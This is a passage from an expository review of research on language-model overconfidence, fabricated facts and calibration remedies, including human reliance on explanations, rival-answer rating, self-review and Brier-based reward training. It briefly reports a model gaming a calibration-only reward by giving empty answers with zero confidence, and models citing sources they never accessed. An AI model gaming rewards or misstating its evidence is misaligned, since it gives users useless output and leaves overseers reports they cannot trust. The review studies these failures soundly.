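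Whether reasoning hurt detection depended on the documents and the measure. On questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised the share of unsupported answers that QwQ-32B caught at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%, because reasoning led to few false alarms on those questions. In the safety task, reasoning lowered the model's detection rate from 30.6% to 16.8% with token probability, but raised it from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated confidence. For hallucinations, averaging the token probabilities from both modes worked best, catching 58.0% at the 1% limit, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it.

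### How explanations affect people who read them

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested whether reading an explanation makes people believe a claim. One of their five claims was that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Some participants read only the claim, while others also read that people stayed at home and avoided the infected, and that the rich fled to the country. This explanation describes how quarantines might have worked but gives no evidence that they ended the plague. Among 130 participants, average confidence in the claims was 59% without explanations and 70% with them.

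In a second experiment, the claims came from a named speaker in a short conversation. Explanations raised participants' confidence in the claims from 51% to 62% and their ratings of the speaker's reliability from 45% to 58%. Most of the effect on belief seemed to come through the speaker's perceived reliability. To test this, Tešić and Hahn gave 959 people versions in which the speaker was either an expert or a layperson. An explanation raised confidence in a layperson's claims by about 11 points and in an expert's by about 5.

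An explanation is a weaker reason to trust a language model than to trust a person. A student who can describe how quarantines worked has probably read about them, but a language model can produce details for a false answer as easily as for a true one.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations from models make people more confident in the answers. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each was right. In the main comparison, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model.

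People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, both close to chance. The models' own token probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey. Wording had a strong effect, and when the stated doubt matched the token probability, people's confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

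### Showing people the model's reasoning

The explanations in Steyvers's study were short and written after the answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, instead gave participants an edited version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The 752 participants decided whether to hire job candidates, first alone and then with the model's advice. In the second half of the experiment, they were also told how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and knew that the model lacked this information.

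Participants should have overruled the model more often at this stage, but seeing its reasoning made them less willing to do so. They agreed with 77.3% of its recommendations when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version with one argument, and 81.7% when they saw a long version with three arguments for the same recommendation. The extra length made almost no difference, unlike in Steyvers's study, possibly because agreeing with a recommendation is a yes-or-no choice, which can hide a small change in confidence.

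In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. The participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Half the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
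|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown arguments on both sides, as one would expect from the experiments on considering alternatives, but the difference of about seven percentage points could be due to chance.

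Explanations help more when the reader can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. People who saw only its answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. On visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Readers can test an argument about a logic question using only the question itself, but they can't check a claim about Mylopoulos's fellowship that way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which used general-knowledge questions, provides the closest evidence on facts. According to Palod, its explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong.

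The format of the reasoning also affects how people judge it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats, some with planted errors. People preferred reasoning organised into plans or subproblems, but found errors more easily in plain step-by-step text. The preferred formats were also associated with high trust and little willingness to check. Visible hesitation can instead increase doubt, as a few participants in *ReTrace* (2025) reported after seeing a model repeatedly check itself.

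### Reading an explanation and producing one

People tend to become more confident in something after explaining it themselves, which is known as the explanation effect. Reading an explanation can also increase confidence, but for partly different reasons. A student who explains why risk-taking helps firefighters has to search for the reasons, while someone who reads the explanation is given them and may also come to trust the writer.

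Length should therefore affect writers and readers differently. People who had to list ten alternatives seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few. Someone reading the finished list doesn't experience that difficulty, so a long explanation can persuade its readers while leaving its writer less convinced. None of these studies compared people who wrote an explanation with people who read the same one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

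A language model resembles a person producing an explanation while it writes a reasoning trace, but it is closer to a person reading one when it then checks the answer. This is because it can easily see that support was hard to find only if it wrote that down.

Tu and colleagues compared the two roles by having models judge their own answers, both immediately after giving them and as separate readers. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers as their author. As a separate reader, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. The 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, but the 32-billion-parameter version accepted slightly fewer answers as their author (79.5%) than as a separate reader (83.9%). For the smaller models, reading the trace therefore had about the same effect as having written it. The size of that effect is uncertain, since the trace raised Qwen3-8B's acceptance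 rate by 8 points here but by 30 in the main experiment, which used different questions.

A model rereading its own trace differs from other readers because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. A second model may know which album "21 Guns" is on, but the model that got it wrong may have no better information when it checks. Its confidence may also reflect more than the evidence in the trace. In 14 of 16 tests of reasoning models, Kumaran found that stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model later kept its answer than to whether the answer was right.

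## Ways to make a model's confidence fit its knowledge

If gpt-oss-20b never learned a date, only looking it up can supply it. Other remedies can at best lower the model's confidence in 2005 to match the small chance that 2005 is right, so that the model declines to answer or the user knows not to rely on the answer. Researchers have tried having models consider other answers, review their reasoning or answer several times, and have also tried changing how models learn to state confidence.

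### Asking for several answers at once

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) borrowed from psychology the idea of considering alternatives. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models to give one, two or four guesses at each question, with a probability for each, in a single reply, and they took the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

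| Model and questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |

Extra guesses improved calibration a lot where the models were badly calibrated and made little difference on TriviaQA, where they were already well calibrated. They did less to help the models rank correct answers above wrong ones by confidence. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. With four guesses instead of one, ChatGPT's score on this measure rose slightly on TriviaQA and SciQ but fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. Giving more guesses mostly lowered the models'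 stated confidence, as listing contrary reasons seems to do in people.

Asking the model for a second answer also improved calibration more than reasoning did. When ChatGPT rated its confidence in a second turn, its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 0.131 after a direct answer, 0.110 after step-by-step reasoning, and 0.047 after two guesses without reasoning.

The method lengthens the reply only slightly, but it doesn't help every model. When Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models for five guesses, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were better calibrated than with other prompts, at about the same accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less accurate and worse calibrated, perhaps because thinking about false answers led it to switch to one.

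### Rating each rival separately

A model that rates its guesses together can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 100%, regardless of the probability it would give each guess alone. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) therefore has the model rate each answer in a separate prompt.

Suppose a model answers 2005 to the question about John Mylopoulos. In separate prompts, it gives a confidence of 0.8 to 2005, 0.7 to 2004 and 0.5 to 2008. At most one of these years can be right, but the ratings add up to 2.0. Dividing each by the total makes them sum to one, and confidence in 2005 falls to 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4. In general,

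Adjusted confidence in A = C(A) / max(1, C(A) + sum of C over the rivals)

where C is the separate rating. This is the calculation that Sieck and colleagues used for people, with one addition. If the ratings total less than 1, they stay as they are, because the list may not include the right answer.

The method relies on what Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. When a model has little information about a claim, the claim's appearance in the prompt may by itself raise the model's confidence in it. A model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan, for example, might give 60% confidence to both 1980 and 1990 as Kang's birth year. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's confidence ratings for ten candidate answers added up to more, on average, when its main answer was wrong. Dividing each rating by this total should therefore lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, which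 improves ranking as well as calibration.

The competing answers are ones to which the model itself assigns high probability. A small second model checks whether two answers mean the same thing, so that "New York" and "New York City" aren't counted as competing answers. Without this check, expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also combined the adjusted rating with agreement among repeated answers, weighting the two equally. In the next table, confidence in a single answer is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, which is closer to a token probability than to a percentage the model writes out. When the model gives ten guesses in one reply, it does write percentages for them.

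| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one answer | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Rivals rated separately | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
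| Rivals and agreement combined | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

Rating rivals separately improved both measures for all three models, but asking for ten guesses in one reply improved ECE only for GPT-4.1. On biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote, the combined method cut ECE for individual claims from 0.433 to 0.076.

The combined method needs about ten calls to the model per question and 32% more computing than ten repeated answers alone. It also works less well on commercial services that hide token probabilities. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests on SimpleQA, its AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.762 to 0.697 for Gemini without these probabilities. The method also can't correct a firm misconception. If a model gives its false answer a confidence of 0.9 and two alternatives 0.05 each, the total is already 1, so the false answer keeps its 0.9.

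These results suggest that a model does not have to argue for rival answers, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for no arguments and confidence still came closer to accuracy. But it does have to rate each one. In its Mylopoulos trace, gpt-oss-20b only mentioned other years and still settled on 2005. Arguments might also help, as they did for Sieck's students, who became less overconfident when they had to explain each option, but neither Tian nor Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this on models.

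### Looking for flaws in the reasoning

Yoon and colleagues found that most of the calibration benefit of a reasoning trace came from the parts that considered something other than the final answer. A separate review could supply such doubts when the original trace lacks them. Mei and colleagues tested this with what they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence. In a new session, it receives the question, reasoning and answer, and rates its confidence again, but can't change the answer.

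The researchers compared three instructions for the second session:

- The neutral prompt asks the model to think about the reasoning and shows the first confidence rating.
- The critical prompt asks it to identify flaws and also shows the first rating.
- The strictest prompt asks it to identify flaws but leaves the first rating out.

The main example is the trace in which the model dated Jasper Johns's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence. When asked to find flaws, the model wrote that the reasoning relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%. The review identified only that the trace contained no evidence for 1961 in particular. It didn't find the right year, 1969, or any evidence against 1961.

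Mei and colleagues ran the test with o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimpleQA, GPQA and StrategyQA. The neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE across models and datasets, because of an increase on SimpleQA. Both prompts that asked for flaws lowered the average, with the largest drop on SimpleQA. The strictest prompt slightly raised ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were mostly right and less overconfident to begin with.

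The average does not show that the review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude, whose share of ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On one chemistry question, Claude gave a wrong answer with 90% confidence, and all three reviews raised this to 95%. The researchers could not explain the difference between models because Claude's workings are not public.

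Another SimpleQA question shows what can make a review fail. All three models were wrong about when the Pakistani minister Khusro Bakhtiar announced that the government was considering a business council with China. The correct answer is June 2019.

| Model and answer | First rating | Neutral | Critical | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, June 2016 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2019 | 40% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
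| DeepSeek-R1, December 2018 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The reviews marked down o3-mini's trace because it contained only a vague recollection of news reports. DeepSeek-R1's trace named a meeting, gave its date and referred to official sources, although the model had no internet access. The neutral review accepted these references as evidence. The critical review faulted the trace for citing no specific documents but took off only five points. The strictest review claimed that official records confirmed the date. A review by the same model may therefore fail when the false support in the reasoning is most specific. Claude's fall to 10% is also less impressive than it looks, because that review criticized the trace for not giving an exact month.

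The review requires running the model a second time on every question. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so some of the improvement could come from lower confidence ratings on all answers, right or wrong. On SimpleQA, where every model got fewer than 40% of the answers right, that alone would reduce ECE. A little evidence suggests that the reviews were more selective. When o3-mini correctly answered that Sirius belongs to an animal constellation, all three reviews left its confidence at 100%.

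### Telling a model to think again

Simply asking a model to reconsider takes less work than a review but gives worse results. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 to answer 187 questions about causes, 250 about logical fallacies and 46 statistical puzzles. Then, in the same conversation, they told the models, "Please think again carefully". The models could change their answers, unlike in Mei's experiment.

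GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral became less accurate on the second attempt, while GPT-4o did not. All three were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral also changed too many right ones. The answers that the models kept were more often right, so keeping an answer was some evidence that it was correct.

However, the wording of the request mattered so much that persistence is hard to read as confidence. After the plain request, Mistral kept 13% of its answers to the questions about causes. It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for a confidence score, then explained that they always ask models to double-check. The same change raised the share from 39% to 65% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 83% to 98% for GPT-4o. Asking for a score directly was no better on the fallacy questions, where GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo reported 100% confidence in every answer, although at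 most 70% of their first answers were right.

### Asking the same question several times

A researcher can measure confidence by the agreement among independent answers instead of relying on what the model reports about itself. The researcher runs the model several times from the start, groups answers that mean the same thing, and uses each group's share of the total as the confidence in that answer. In the earlier example of five traces, confidence in the answer 1961 would be 40% instead of 95%.

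Measuring agreement among repeated answers catches guesses that vary from run to run. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so this method would give each a confidence of only 33%. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's SimpleQA experiment, agreement among ten answers cut ECE by more than half for both models compared with rating one answer, and AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

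But agreement shows only that a model is consistent. If every trace makes the same mistake, agreement is 100%, and the stopping rule that Hiremath and Hiremath proposed would miss the mistake too. Tian and colleagues' results are consistent with this weakness. With ten samples per question, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 on TriviaQA but 0.451 on TruthfulQA, which asks about false beliefs that many people and texts repeat. GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 on TriviaQA and 0.445 on TruthfulQA.

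Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the number of samples from ten to 100 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, but calibration hardly improved. The 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computing as the combined method, which was still better calibrated. Even ten samples take a lot of computing for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens each time.

### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, however confident it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and

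Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer stated at 0.9 scores 0 − 0.81 = −0.81, while the same answer stated at 0.2 scores −0.04. A right answer scores 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and only 0.36 at 0.2, so the model doesn't gain by always stating low confidence.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

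This is highest, at p², when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Because p² grows with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Other penalties can break this balance. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless. A logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, had a similar effect in a small prediction game, but not when they trained on real questions.

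The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. One of the two necessary paragraphs was removed from a third of the questions, and both were removed from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. It wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong, and then its confidence. On ordinary HotpotQA questions with all the evidence, its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% after training for correctness alone.

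The researchers then tested the model on recall questions, which were not part of its training.

| Training | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |

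On TriviaQA, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy nearly closed. On SimpleQA, if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 100% to about 46%, still well above its 12% accuracy.

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained for correctness alone named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty named "Dr. David W. Schiedek", apparently an invented person, but then wrote that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography and gave a confidence of 25%. The training did not stop the model from fabricating a name, but a service that withholds answers below 50% confidence would have withheld this one.

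Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its analysis of doubts, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained just for correctness lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis also made replies more than twice as long.

They also compared RLCR with a reward that gives 0.5 points of partial credit for answering "I don't know". The model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA when it was not allowed to abstain during the test. Such a reward teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below one half, but not how far above or below.

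### Later work on calibration rewards

Several papers from 2026 found limits to this kind of training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before such training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce ratings that a model produces, so a model that almost never writes "20%" is seldom rewarded for it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few high ratings but was no better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones.

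Their solution is to show the model a wider range of confidence ratings before reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each training question 50 times, and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 10 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. The model then trains on an equal number of examples at each target value. This improved calibration and ranking with all five reward methods they tried. These results are for mathematics and general reasoning, not factual recall.

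*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar failure on facts. Over 437 steps of training on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward, the average confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned the method only lightly, so the result shows only that the reward doesn't work automatically. Their own method, self-distillation, reached an ECE of 0.031 without reinforcement learning.

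*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the clustering to written numbers and replaces them with a confidence value that training can adjust directly. Its experiments cover mathematics and programming. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written numbers but also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning process.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind RLCR, combines that method with considering alternatives. It trains a model to give three different answers in a single chain of thought, with a confidence for each, and averages the Brier penalty over the three. When only one answer can be right, the three confidences must add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA questions with evidence removed, the model used 622 tokens on average, compared with 1,782 for three separate runs of a model trained with ordinary RLCR. Its first answer was right about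 as often (19% against 17%). The paper also reports better calibration for the set of answers as a whole.

All these methods require access to the model's parameters and a large set of questions with known answers, so developers can use them but users of commercial chatbots can't.

### Checking individual claims

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so a single confidence rating for the whole answer is of little use. *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) splits model-written biographies and their reasoning traces into individual facts. The method labels how certain the trace sounds about each fact, links each claim in the biography to the reasoning behind it, and uses these links to filter out doubtful claims. In preliminary results, facts stated with high certainty in the trace were more likely to appear in the biography and to be correct, and filtering could make the biographies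 more accurate.

The filter depends on the trace containing visible doubt. It would probably catch a fact that a model introduced with "maybe" and never returned to, but it might miss the worst cases of inflated confidence, because longer reasoning can remove the "maybe", as it did in the Mylopoulos trace.

Looking claims up avoids this problem because the evidence comes from outside the model. FactScore, the evaluation method that Wang and Stengel-Eskin used for biographies, breaks a text into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. They used it to grade the models, but a service could run the same check before showing an answer, though this would add to the cost. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested only two small models on biographies because checking the claims with GPT-4.1 was expensive.

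Lookup fails when the source is wrong or doesn't cover the fact. Wikipedia may not give the year of every professor's fellowship, and a missing entry isn't evidence that the claim is false. But when the source contains the fact, lookup can correct 2005 to 1993, while every other remedy can at most lower the model's confidence in 2005.

### Which remedies researchers tested on fabricated facts

In these experiments, wrong answers to SimpleQA questions come closest to fabricated facts, although a model may have learned some of them wrongly rather than made them up. Researchers used SimpleQA to test separately rated rivals, agreement among samples, reviews that look for flaws, and the original RLCR reward. They tested Tian's multiple guesses and the self-distillation method on TriviaQA, which is easier. They also tried separately rated rivals and Xu's filter on biographies, where models can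 invent details freely.

The evidence for simply asking a model to reconsider comes only from causal judgement, logic and statistics. Results for Wang and colleagues' wider range of training ratings and for the directly adjustable confidence value cover only reasoning, mathematics or programming. Puri's three-answer training used medical diagnosis, programming and HotpotQA questions with missing evidence. No comparable test here measures how external lookup affects confidence in fabricated facts. None of these experiments applied a remedy at several reasoning budgets, which would show whether it still works after a model has generated thousands of tokens supporting a guess.
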